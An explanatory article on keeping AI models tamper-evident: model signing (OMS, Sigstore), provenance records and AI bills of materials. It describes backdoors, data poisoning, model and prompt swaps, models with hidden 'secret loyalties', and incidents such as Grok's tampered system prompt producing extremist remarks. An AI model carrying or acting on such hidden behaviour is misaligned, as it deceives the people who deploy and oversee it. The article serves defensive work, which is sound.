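# Tamper-evident governance of AI models and vendor security attestations

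## What does it mean for an AI model to be tamper-evident?

An AI model is tamper-evident when anyone checking it can tell whether it has been changed since a known party approved it. The term comes from packaging and hardware. A seal on a medicine bottle does not stop a thief from opening the bottle, but the next person can see that the seal is broken. For a model, digital signatures, records of how the developer made it and logs of who changed what serve the same purpose as the seal. Tamper-evident governance means keeping these signatures, records and logs so that unauthorised changes can be detected.

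Tamper evidence is needed because most organisations that use an AI model did not train it, and many do not run it either. A language model is a set of large files of numbers, called weights, which are produced by training and determine how the model behaves. A bank that sends customers' questions to such a model over the internet never sees these files. It has a contract, a web address and a model name, and it relies on other companies for assurance that the model answering today is the one its staff tested in the spring. Suppliers offer that assurance in security statements that they sign themselves or pay an auditor to examine. Depending on its wording, such a statement may cover the model or only the company that supplies it.

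### From training data to the buyer

*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), follows a model through its life and marks the points where someone could interfere. Suppose an insurer uses a language model to summarise claims.

The developer starts by collecting and cleaning text, much of it from the public web. Anyone who can publish on the web can plant text there, hoping the developer will collect it. The people who label the data can mislabel it on purpose, and a bug in a filtering program can corrupt it.

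Next, training software adjusts the weights until the model's outputs come close to the examples. The engineers who run the training can alter the result, as can an intruder with their passwords or a flaw in the software library that does the arithmetic. Human raters score the model's answers during later training, and a malicious rater could reward bad ones. Many developers also save money by starting from another organisation's model and training it further. They then inherit whatever that organisation put into the model, along with anything someone else added before the file reached them.

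The developer saves the finished weights to disk. Often an engineer then quantises them, rounding the numbers to a lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. A quantised model is a new file with different contents, and Chaudhuri and colleagues want a separate record for it.

Some developers release the weights on a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face from which anyone can download them. Anyone who breaks into the hub, or into the developer's account on it, can replace the file. Other files on hubs are harmful from the start. Chaudhuri and colleagues recount that in 2023 and early 2024, several freely shared models turned out to contain code that could steal data from the downloader's machine or open it to attackers. Other developers keep the weights private and run the model themselves or through a cloud company. In either case, an inference provider, a company that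 runs the model and answers requests to it, loads a file onto its machines. The provider's staff choose that file and can later switch to a different one.

The software firm is last in line. It builds the claims tool, adds its own instructions and sells the result to the insurer. A data contractor, a developer, an inference provider and the software firm have all had the power to change the system that produces a summary before a clerk reads it. The insurer's contract is with the software firm.

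An expert can take ordinary software apart and work out what it does, but Chaudhuri and colleagues consider this impossible for a model's weights because there are too many of them. Testing covers only a small fraction of the possible inputs. This makes it especially important to know where a model file came from and whether it has changed since.

### The parts around the weights

Even a perfect guarantee about the weights would leave gaps, because several other components shape what the user gets:

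- The **system prompt** is text that the operator places ahead of every conversation, with instructions about tone, subjects and limits. Anyone with access can rewrite it in seconds.
- The **tokenizer** converts text into the numbers that the model takes in, and converts its output back. With an altered tokenizer, the model receives something other than what the user typed.
- **Adapters** are small files of extra weights that an operator loads on top of the main ones to specialise the model. The main file stays identical while the behaviour changes.
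- **Safety filters** are separate programs, often smaller models, that screen requests and answers.
- **Serving settings** include the numerical precision, the amount of text the model may take in, the randomness of its word choice and the rule for routing a request to one model or another.

In a well-known failure, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok then answered questions about baseball, video games and the name of a streaming service with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa, Newsday (2025) reported. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change bypassed xAI's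 review process. Newsday attributed it to an employee, but xAI named nobody and gave no technical detail.

According to xAI, the edit did not involve the weights, so a check of the weight files would have passed on both 13 and 14 May. People outside the company noticed the edit only because it was so clumsy, and a subtler instruction might have lasted much longer. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, inferred that someone had hard-coded the answer, since Grok kept making nearly identical points whatever the question.

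xAI promised extra checks on prompt changes and a round-the-clock monitoring team, and it began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The value of publication came into question within two months, when Grok posted antisemitic material. The company again blamed the prompt and not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The fault had come in with an update on 7 July to code upstream of the chatbot, as xAI explained in a thread quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). But a sentence that xAI quoted from the faulty prompt appeared nowhere in the history of its published prompts, as the programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out. xAI was updating the public copy by hand. Willison's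 advice was to have it update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Without some such link, a published prompt is only a claim about what is running.

Most of xAI's competitors published less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having no transparency about the system prompts of their frontier systems. Anthropic published prompts and committed to logging its changes to them, but those updates do not apply to its API, which other companies' software uses to call the model.

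### What a changed model could do

*AI Integrity*, a report by Banerjee and Aarne (2026) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the fullest list of harms. It defines AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour, and describes four ways a system can lose it.

*Sabotage* makes the model less capable or more expensive to run, and routine performance tests tend to reveal it. *Ideological bias* tilts the model's answers towards a political position. Because the tilt shows up across many conversations, testers can find it by asking repeatedly about sensitive subjects. Removing it is harder, and people disagree about what counts as neutral.

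A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only under chosen conditions. For example, a coding model might write sound code except when it recognises a government project, where it inserts a security flaw. Tests that don't include the trigger won't detect the backdoor. Banerjee described the attacker's trade-off in an earlier blog post. A trigger as broad as "any American codebase" would probably go off during the developer's own testing, while an obscure phrase is easier to hide but affects only the few places where it occurs.

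It is unclear how often this happens outside laboratories. Banerjee and Aarne write that such attacks are already under way, and cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who planted text in public code that DeepSeek's R1 model then trained on. Banerjee's post gives a different example, in which Pliny's writings on X accidentally gave Grok 4 a backdoor. These examples show that public text can create a backdoor, but they are weak evidence of hostile campaigns.

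Banerjee and Aarne rank a *secret loyalty* as the gravest harm in the long term. A model with one would pursue an attacker's interests in many kinds of situations, without a trigger, and would hide that it was doing so. They judged that models at the time lacked the situational awareness and agency for this but might acquire both in the near future.

Their list of likely attackers includes states, insiders, terrorist groups and misaligned AI agents. It leaves out criminals seeking money, on the ground that corrupting a model pays badly compared with stealing it. But money is the obvious motive for a fifth harm, *silent substitution*, in which an inference provider sells access to a large model and quietly answers some requests with a smaller or more heavily quantised one, saving a little on each. Even if the substitute contains nothing malicious, the buyer has paid for a different model,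 and every test and approval on file is for the model it replaced.

Of these harms, tamper evidence is well suited to substitution and to what Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned copy elsewhere and puts it in place of the real weights. They also mention a prompt swap, which could supply the trigger for a backdoor already in the model. Tamper evidence does much less against poison that entered with the training data, because the developer will approve the poisoned model in good faith and every later check will confirm that it hasn't changed since.

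### Secret weights and unaltered weights

Companies that talk about protecting their weights often mean protecting them from theft. Information security calls this goal confidentiality and separates it from integrity and from availability, which means keeping the service running. A thief who copies the weights doesn't change the original model or the answers the buyer gets from it, but an attacker who swaps the weights, possibly without ever reading the originals, makes the buyer's answers come from the attacker's model. Openly released weights are not secret, but it still matters a great deal whether a downloaded copy is genuine.

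Some defences, such as limits on who can log in to the servers, serve both goals, but others serve only one. Encrypting a stored file makes a stolen copy useless, but it does not stop an authorised engineer from deploying the wrong model. A promise of zero data retention, under which a provider does not store requests and answers after processing them, keeps the buyer's data secret but does not affect which model processes it. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has had less attention than confidentiality or availability. Companies already have a reason to protect availability because outages cost them revenue, and the research institute RAND has published a framework for protecting weights from theft. Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent for integrity.

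### Hashes and signatures

The basic tool for detecting a change is the hash, a short string computed from a file. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, compares a hash function to a fingerprint of the file. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64 characters whether the input is one word or a terabyte of model weights. The inputs "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single bit in standard text encoding, but their hashes begin 2cf24dba and 185f8db3.

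A good hash function also makes it infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash as a given file. Without this property, called second-preimage resistance, an attacker could adjust a poisoned model until its hash matched the original's.

An attacker who can replace a file on a website can usually also replace the hash printed next to it. A digital signature deals with this by tying the hash to a private key that only the developer holds. In a toy version of RSA, a common signature method, suppose a model has three weights, 2, 5 and 7, and its hash is the last digit of their sum, 4. The developer's private key is 7, and the public key is the pair 3 and 33.

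- To sign, the developer raises the hash to the power 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. Since 4⁷ = 16,384, the signature is 16.
- To check, the buyer raises the signature to the power 3 and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. Since 16³ = 4,096, the result is 4, which matches the hash of the file.
- If someone changes the weight 5 to a 6, the hash of the file becomes 5. The signature still gives 4, and the check fails.

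Numbers this small provide no security, since anyone could find a valid signature by trying all 33 possibilities. The toy hash is also insecure, because the weights 3, 4 and 7 would pass too. In real use, the number that replaces 33 has more than 600 digits.

A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed these exact bytes. It is not evidence that the model is safe or that the developer knew everything in it.

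### Evident, resistant and proof

People described computer hardware as tamper-evident before they applied the term to AI models. *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (Weingart, 2000), a survey of ways to protect hardware, distinguishes three kinds of equipment. Tamper-resistant equipment makes an attack laborious, as a bank vault does. Tamper-responding equipment detects an intrusion, like a burglar alarm, and may erase its secrets in response. Tamper-evident equipment keeps a trace of the break-in. For example, it may be coated in white paint that bleeds red when scratched.

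The owner of a vault may never learn of a burglary that leaves no obvious trace. A seal doesn't stop the burglar, and Weingart stresses that it works only if someone has the job of inspecting it and does so. Evidence of tampering with a model also has to be checked. Developers routinely save snapshots during training and record how well each one performs, so crude damage to the weights should be noticeable. But Banerjee would not be surprised if companies in a hurry never looked.

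Passwords, encryption and a rule that two people must approve each deployment are forms of tamper resistance. Comparing the running model's hash with the approved model's hash is a form of tamper evidence. "Tamper-proof" would mean that nobody can make any change, which no known measure achieves, but the term is common. Chaudhuri and colleagues use the term for signed records of how a model was made, and Banerjee and Aarne use it for logs. Signatures make changes to such records detectable but do not prevent them.

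Detecting tampering requires an approved hash, access to the model file, and someone to compare the file's hash with the approved one. A buyer who downloads the weights can have all three, but a buyer who uses the model over the internet cannot compute the hash of a file on another company's server and has to rely on someone else's report of it.

### Two meanings of "attestation"

Either the company or the machine can supply such a report, and both kinds are called attestation. NIST's *attestation* entry defines the term in one sense as issuing a statement that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met. Another definition is a digital signature over measurements stored in hardware, which the requester then validates. The measurements are typically hashes of the software the machine has loaded.

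From here on, *vendor attestation* means a statement by a supplier or an auditor the supplier hires, and *hardware attestation* means a report signed by a chip. A vendor attestation can cover a whole company over a year, and its reliability depends on the honesty and diligence of the people behind it. A hardware attestation covers one machine at one moment, and the buyer has to trust the chip's maker. A sales brochure that calls a service "attested" could be referring to either kind.

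## How can a buyer check that a model file is the one its maker released?

A buyer can check a downloaded model against its maker's digital signature. This takes more bookkeeping than checking a single file, because the download is usually a folder containing the weights, the tokenizer and the configuration files that the loading software needs. Large weights are split into several files. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), Hugging Face recommended files of about 20 gigabytes and accepted none larger than 50.

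If the developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine a weight file from one release with a tokenizer from another, and every signature would still be valid. Signing the whole folder together prevents this. But the developer then has to sign the folder again after even a one-line edit, and a buyer who needs only part of the model has to download and check all of it.

The OpenSSF Model Signing specification, or OMS, gets around this by signing a list of the files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body concerned with the security of freely shared software, published it in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, which works for models of any type and size. Signing and checking go like this:

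1. The developer's software computes a hash of every file in the folder. It can hash a very large file in pieces, so that several processors share the work.
2. It writes the file names and their hashes into a list, the manifest.
3. The developer signs the manifest.
4. The developer publishes the manifest and signature together in one small file, called model.sig by default, alongside the model. The model's own files stay as they were.
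5. The buyer downloads everything and checks the signature on the manifest.
6. The buyer's software hashes each downloaded file again and compares the results with the manifest. The buyer loads the model only if they all match.

A free tool called model-signing has one command for the developer to sign a model and another for the buyer to verify it. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group that includes Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Its paper *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) adds that the developer can compute a single root hash for the whole manifest. Contracts and approval records can then refer to the model by that hash.

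The manifest covers the weights, tokenizer and configuration files, but not the system prompt or separately downloaded adapters.

### One altered weight file

The toy signature scheme from earlier can show what happens when an attacker changes one piece of a model. The hash of a file is again the last digit of the sum of its weights, the developer's private key is 7, and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. This time the weights come in three files.

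| File | Weights | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 2, 5, 7 | 4 |
| Part 2 | 1, 8, 3 | 2 |
| Part 3 | 6, 6, 9 | 1 |

The manifest lists the hashes 4, 2 and 1. They add up to 7, so the hash of the manifest is 7. To sign it, the developer computes 7⁷ = 823,543, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 28, as the signature. A buyer checks the signature by computing 28³ = 21,952 and dividing by 33. The remainder is 7, which matches the manifest's hash.

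Now an intruder at the model hub changes the 8 in part 2 to a 9. The signature on the manifest is still valid, because the intruder hasn't changed the manifest. But the hash of part 2 is 3, and the manifest lists 2, so the comparison fails.

The intruder could also edit the manifest to list 3 for part 2. The manifest's hash then becomes 8, but the signature still gives 7, so the check fails one step earlier.

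An attacker's remaining option is to discard the developer's signature and sign the new manifest with a different key. Every cryptographic check then passes, so only buyers who require the developer's key, rather than accepting any valid signature, will notice. For this reason, the model-signing tool has no default setting for verification, and the buyer has to state whose signature to expect.

Red Hat's engineers ran the signing tool on Granite 3.2, a small language model from IBM. They signed the model, verified it, deleted one configuration file and ran the verification again. The second check failed with the message "Signature mismatch".

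To detect an impersonator, a buyer must check the signature against the real developer's name. In 2023 researchers uploaded a doctored model, PoisonGPT, under an account name one letter away from the real developer's. In a blog post that year, Google (2023) argued that signing makes such attacks detectable, because the altered model would either fail verification or be traceable to the culprit. But the owner of a lookalike account can sign as that account, and a buyer who misreads the name will see the verification succeed. The culprit may be traced only later, or not at all.

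### What the attacker has to steal

OMS lets the developer choose how to prove who signed. In the simplest arrangement, the developer makes a pair of keys and publishes the public one. The buyer should get that key from somewhere other than the download page, where an intruder could replace it along with the model. To forge a signature, an attacker needs only a copy of the private key, so the developer may not notice the theft. The attacker can then sign anything in the developer's name until buyers stop trusting the key. Storing the private key in a hardware device that signs on request, which the tool supports, makes it much harder to copy.

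With a certificate, a third party called a certificate authority confirms that a public key belongs to a named organisation. The buyer has to trust the authority but doesn't have to collect a key from every developer. An attacker can still steal the developer's private key or trick the authority into issuing a false certificate. The authority can revoke a certificate after a theft, but this helps only buyers whose software checks for revocations.

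Sigstore, a free signing service, lets developers sign models without a long-lived key. The developer, or the automated job that trains the model, logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that login and expires after about ten minutes. The software signs the manifest and deletes the private key. Sigstore records the signing in a public transparency log, an append-only record that anyone can search. To verify the model, the buyer specifies the account name and login provider they expect in the signature.

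An attacker therefore has to take over the login or the automated job authorized to sign, and the false signature also leaves an entry in the log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents the log as a defence against a rogue insider who releases a model in the company's name. This defence requires someone to watch the log, and Sigstore's documentation for its signing tool, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), advises signers to monitor it for unexpected uses of their identity.

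| Method | What the buyer needs to know | What the attacker needs | Public trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key pair | The developer's public key | The private key | None |
| Certificate | Which authority to trust, and the developer's name | The private key, or a false certificate | Usually none |
| Sigstore | The developer's account and login provider | The login, or control of the signing job | An entry in the log |

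Taking over the automated job is a realistic attack. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, which makes widely used image-recognition software. According to *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026), the first malicious releases came out of the project's own release process with valid signed statements of origin. The attackers uploaded a later batch using a stolen password-like token, and those releases had no such statements. This difference later helped investigators tell the two batches apart, but a user who checked the first batch when it came out would have found nothing wrong.

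Some buyers skip signatures and record a model's hash when they first download it. This takes little effort and catches any later change. But a recorded hash cannot show whether the bytes were right in the first place, as Nesbitt (2026) points out about ordinary software in *Signing is for the bad days*.

Recording a hash solves a problem that signatures don't. A Sigstore signature can be verified long after its ten-minute certificate expires, because otherwise nobody could check last year's model. If a developer finds a backdoor in version 1 and releases version 2, the signature on version 1 is still valid, so anyone who controls the download site can serve version 1 again and it will pass the check. To catch this, the buyer needs a record of which version it approved, and the root hash is convenient to record.

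### Forging a signature without the key

All of this assumes that the checking software and the mathematics are sound, and in late 2026 both came into doubt.

On 22 November the security company Chainguard reported a flaw in Sigstore that let an attacker with one stolen login token forge signatures indefinitely. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* traces the flaw to Ed25519, a common signature scheme. To check a signature, software multiplies the public key by a number derived from the message. Sigstore accepted a public key that behaves like zero in this arithmetic, so the message has no effect on the result and a single 64-byte signature is valid for every message. Because the signature never changes, a timestamp obtained during the ten minutes when the certificate is valid still works for files the attacker attaches the signature to a year later.

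Sigstore's maintainers fixed their Go, Rust and Python software the same day. The model-signing tool depends on the Python version, so buyers who check models with it should make sure they have the update. NVD's *CVE-2026-54787 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a different fault found earlier in the year, in which Sigstore's Go library accepted signatures made with long-lived keys that had expired.

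The doubt about the mathematics could be much more serious. In early December the US National Security Agency urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, meaning methods designed to withstand quantum computers, after AI companies disclosed discoveries that affect some systems in use. The agency did not say what was broken. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Valsorda (2026) infers from the text that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". These include Ed25519 and the very common P-256. The advisory's list of algorithms to look out for includes every elliptic curve except two larger ones and omits RSA.

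If Valsorda is right, an attacker with enough computing power could work out a private key from the public one without having to steal it. The model-signing documentation uses P-256 in its example of making a key pair. US officials said there was no immediate and widespread threat. But Martin (2026) reported in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate* that Google's Chrome browser will, from March 2027, show a full-page warning on websites that rely on a certificate authority signing with P-256.

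Valsorda recommends moving to ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme, with 3,072-bit RSA or the larger curve P-384 as temporary alternatives. The October 2025 release of the model-signing tool accepts P-384 but not ML-DSA for keys held in a hardware device. Buyers who rely on signed models therefore have good reason to ask the developer which signature algorithm it uses.

### A genuine signature on a bad model

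A signature does not show that a model is safe, even if the cryptography is flawless. When Google announced the first stable version of the tool, it said users could trust a signed model "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". That is a large assumption, because an intruder may edit the weights before the developer signs them.

CoSAI recommends that developers sign a model as soon as training produces it, because an insider could otherwise change it before publication. It also recommends a second signature at release.

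CoSAI claims that signing makes developers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when something fails. This is hard to believe, because a signature establishes who released the faulty model, which could help the injured customer as much as the developer.

### Three levels of maturity

CoSAI sorts organisations' use of signing into three levels. At the first, *basic artifact integrity*, the developer signs the finished model as a sealed package. The buyer learns who signed it and that it hasn't changed since, but nothing about how the developer made it.

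The second level, *signature chaining and lineage*, covers models made from other models. Suppose a model is too large for a bank's servers, so the bank downloads a quantised copy made by a volunteer. The copy's weight files all differ from the originals, so the original developer's signature correctly fails on them. The same happens after fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular job. The volunteer can sign the new copy, but the bank may never have heard of them.

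With chaining, the volunteer's signed record also identifies the original model, and the bank can follow the chain back to a developer it knows. The bank would still be trusting the volunteer's claim that the copy is a faithful conversion with nothing added. To avoid relying on that claim, it could verify the original and do the quantising itself.

At the third level, *structured attestations, model provenance and policy integration*, developers sign detailed statements about a model, and buyers' systems act on them automatically. A statement might identify the training data or give a test score. The buyer's system might be set to reject any model trained on a forbidden dataset or saved in pickle, a file format that can run hidden code when opened.

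Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, tested a rule of this kind on a server cluster. At deployment, the cluster read a validly signed model's AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the model's contents, and rejected the model because of its licence.

Signed statements are still only claims. A signed test score shows who vouches for the score and that nobody has edited it since signing, but the signer may have been careless or dishonest. CoSAI accepts this limitation. Buyers decide whose claims to believe and lower their trust in anyone they catch making a false one.

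CoSAI also expects that organisations at different levels will have to work together, so a buyer with elaborate rules will often receive a model with a plain signature or none. The common tools mostly support the first level. In its October 2025 documentation, Sigstore described signed model cards, which summarise a model's properties, as something for the future.

### Who signs and who checks

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. NVIDIA calls NGC the first major hub to offer signatures for the models it hosts. Signed models carry a badge, and buyers can download the signature and check it with an open-source tool.

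NVIDIA's example of a badge is on a page for Llama 3.1, a model made by Meta. NVIDIA verifies its models with its own certificate, so the buyer can confirm only that the file is the one NVIDIA released. Whether it matches Meta's release depends on how carefully NVIDIA obtained it. NVIDIA also signs just before publication, later than CoSAI would like.

Buyers get the certificate from NGC's servers, so an intruder who controlled those servers could replace the model, signature and certificate together. A cautious buyer would download the certificate once, confirm it with NVIDIA through a separate channel and keep using the saved copy.

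Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models, has tested signing models automatically. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes the process: an author uploads a model as usual, and Kaggle signs it using the author's Kaggle identity and a short-lived Sigstore certificate. Kaggle then verifies the signature and displays the result. OpenSSF lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated OMS, but also calls the work an experiment and a prototype. It is unclear whether Kaggle went on to sign all uploads.

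The drawback of this convenience is that if a thief gets into an author's account, the hub will sign the thief's upload in the author's name. Nesbitt makes the same criticism of software registries that sign whatever they receive. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) observed in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that nothing on model hubs in general indicated that an uploaded model was the one its developers had meant to produce. A signature added at upload cannot show this, because the model could have been changed before it was uploaded.

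Hugging Face has left signing up to developers. When IBM released its Granite 4.0 models in October 2025, it announced that it was signing every version it put there. Nobody seems to have published how many models on any hub have an OMS signature.

The nearest figure is old and counts signed commits, which show who made a particular edit to a repository but do not give the buyer a manifest to check the downloaded folder against. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) examined 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face and found signed commits in 132 of them, or 0.21%. Even those signatures were hard to check independently. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) noted that Hugging Face did not expose its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the website's own display of which signatures were valid.

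Figures on how many buyers verify their downloads are also missing. CoSAI's claim that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model is true only for buyers who run the check. The others rely on the badge the hub displays, which a compromised hub can fake.

The time a check takes can't be what stops buyers from running one. The Llama 3.1 download in NVIDIA's example is about 131 gigabytes, and a computer that hashes one gigabyte per second could hash it in a little over two minutes. Remembering to check at the right moments is harder. Maruseac and colleagues want a check when a model reaches a hub, when a company selects it for an application, and when a developer uses it as the basis for another model. CoSAI would also check just before the software loads the model into memory, since someone could have altered the copy on the buyer's disk months after it passed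 the first check.

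## How can records show what went into a model?

A developer can show what went into a model by keeping a provenance record, a signed statement of how it made the model, which data and code it used, and who ran the training. How far a buyer can rely on the record depends on who wrote it and how much of the work its author could see.

### A record for one fine-tuned model

Suppose the software firm behind the insurer's claims tool fine-tunes an openly released model on 40,000 past claims. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list the facts that a record of such a run should hold. With invented values, and with hashes cut to four characters, the firm's record might look like this:

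| Entry | Content | What the insurer could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Output | claims-summariser 2.1, hash 9f3c | Its own copy of the model |
| Base model | An open model with 8 billion weights, hash c07a | The public release |
| Training data | claims-2025, version 4, hash 41be | The dataset, if the firm shares it |
| Code | Training script, hash 5d21 | The script, if the firm shares it |
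| Software environment | System image with all libraries, hash 2a90 | The image, if the firm shares it |
| Settings | Learning rate, batch size and random seed, hash 6e13 | The settings, if the firm reveals them |
| Hardware | Eight GPUs, driver version, hash 0c4d | Nothing |
| Run | 3 March 2026, 09:10 to 15:42, log hash b4f7 | The log, if the firm shares it |
| Signer | The firm's training service | The service's public key |

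The output hash ties the record to one exact file, so nobody can pass it off as the record of another model. The record includes only a hash of the settings, so the firm can keep them private. If a dispute arises, the firm can reveal the settings and the insurer can confirm that they match the hash.

The insurer can check several entries individually. For example, it can download the public base model, hash it and get c07a, but this doesn't prove that the firm's run started from that model. The insurer has to trust the signer for the central claim, that this run produced 9f3c from c07a and 41be.

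Tan and colleagues write such records as in-toto statements. In-toto is a free framework for signing a record of each step in making software. A statement has a subject (the name and hash of a file) and a predicate (the claims about that file). In the example, the output is the subject and most of the other rows belong to the predicate.

### Linking one stage to the next

Each stage of production has its own record, and hashes connect the records. The job that cleaned the claims data signed a record with the raw data as its input and 41be as its output. The training record has 41be among its inputs and 9f3c as its output. If an engineer then quantises the model, another record has 9f3c as its input and a new hash, d15e, as its output. An insurer that receives d15e can follow the hashes back to the raw claims.

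Suppose an intruder replaces the cleaned data just before training. The training service hashes the file it reads and records 73aa. No cleaning record has 73aa as its output, so the chain breaks there. But if the intruder alters the raw claims before the cleaning job runs, the chain stays intact, because every later record correctly lists the altered files.

A project's owner can also sign a plan that names the expected stages and who may sign for each. In-toto's checking software compares the records with the plan and reports a failure if, for example, someone skipped the evaluation stage or the wrong account signed for training.

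A record that an engineer writes by hand after the fact may contain mistakes or lies. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades build records by how well they are protected against both. At build level 1, a record exists, but the developer may have written it without any safeguard. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign the record. At level 3, the service also isolates each job from the others and keeps its signing key out of the job's reach, so that even the person who wrote the build script cannot easily forge the record.

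In 2023 Google proposed treating a training run as a kind of software build and keeping the same records for it. The fit is imperfect because SLSA version 1.2 has tracks for building software and managing source code but none for training data. Tan and colleagues count data lineage among the problems SLSA largely overlooks. Adoption has also been slow. According to a talk listed in the programme for an October 2026 OpenSSF conference (OpenSSF, 2026), AI models "remain outside" SLSA, in-toto and software bills of materials.

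### Bills of materials

A provenance record usually describes one step, while an AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software in a whole system. The list is most useful when a component turns out to be bad. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and many other image generators. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) recount in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that nobody could list all the models derived from it.

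The two common formats are CycloneDX, from the software-security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both can describe models, datasets and licences in a form that software can read, and both can include hashes. They differ more in how they handle data. In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) criticise CycloneDX for listing datasets without a way to show which one trained the model and which one tested it, and SPDX for treating a dataset as an ordinary file. The criticism of SPDX applies more to older versions than to version 3.0, which has dedicated fields for datasets and can link a model to the data that trained it.

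The more serious weakness of both formats is that whoever writes the bill decides what goes into it, so a correctly formatted file can name the wrong dataset. Signing the bill doesn't change that, and automation doesn't help much if the tool runs only after training. ALOHA, for instance, builds bills for models on Hugging Face from the metadata uploaded with them. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, point out that ALOHA has to assume the upload accurately reflects the training.

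Suppliers and buyers also haven't agreed on what a bill of materials must contain. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of 50 "minimum elements", including hashes of the model and its datasets, the origin of the data and the signature of the bill's author. But the elements "are not mandatory", and an author without access to the model file should enter the hash as unknown. This would apply to any software firm that builds on a model it can reach only through another company's API.

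Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, object that an optional list cannot set a minimum standard. They also consider some entries, such as "security controls", too open-ended for different organisations to fill in consistently. They propose a shorter list of things suppliers could provide today. This seems the better place to start, since a buyer can do little with 50 fields that every supplier interprets differently.

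### Tying the claims to evidence

TAIBOM, designed by Safronov and colleagues, gives each dataset, piece of code, configuration file and set of weights its own signed entry with a hash. It also links the weights to the data and code used to produce them. Anyone with the files can hash them again to check whether one has changed since its owner signed it. If someone reports a security flaw in a training library, the developer can use the links to trace which models it helped to produce.

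Safronov and colleagues released a toolkit but no measurements. Their evaluation compares TAIBOM's features with those of model cards, CycloneDX and SPDX on four tasks, and rates TAIBOM highest on all of them. It overstates TAIBOM's ability to detect poisoned data, one of the four tasks, because hashes reveal changes made after signing but not poisoning that happened earlier. They do acknowledge that their design assumes trustworthy data providers and signing authorities.

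They also suggest that developers could sign only a sample of the blocks in a very large dataset. If the sample covers 1% of the blocks, an attacker who changes only one block goes undetected 99 times out of 100.

TAIBOM does not specify who observes the training. In AIBoMGen, built at Ghent University, the training platform does. A customer uploads data, a starting model and settings, but cannot run their own code. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes all the inputs and outputs, and signs both an in-toto record and a CycloneDX bill of materials. Because the platform writes these records, the customer cannot enter false information about the dataset.

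Vandendriessche and colleagues timed this on one machine with a consumer graphics card. Producing the bill took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training took 13 seconds or 231. However, the longer runs only repeated the training more times. Hashing takes longer as files grow, so the bill for a large language model would take minutes, which is still very little compared with weeks of training.

The restriction on code is a more serious drawback than the time required. The prototype handles only classification and regression in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and a laboratory inventing new training methods could hardly work within those limits. Buyers would also have to trust the platform's operator, which signs everything with a single key. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a service. They concede that well-formed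 but poisoned data would get through.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) is designed to remove the need to trust whoever owns the machines. It runs each stage inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. Software inside this environment hashes the stage's inputs and outputs and signs the record with a key generated there. Each record also contains the hashes of its inputs' own records, so a data supplier can't later substitute a more flattering history of the dataset without causing a hash mismatch. The records go into a transparency log.

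Spoczynski and colleagues at Intel built the prototype on Intel's own protected environment and a modified version of Sigstore's log. They used it to fine-tune two fairly small kinds of model, the language model BERT and a model that ranks search results, and training took less than 8% longer. Their design guards against dishonest cloud providers, model hubs and developers, but it assumes that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities and that the log's operator and the verifiers are honest. Support for attesting GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training large models, was still immature, which left a large practical gap.

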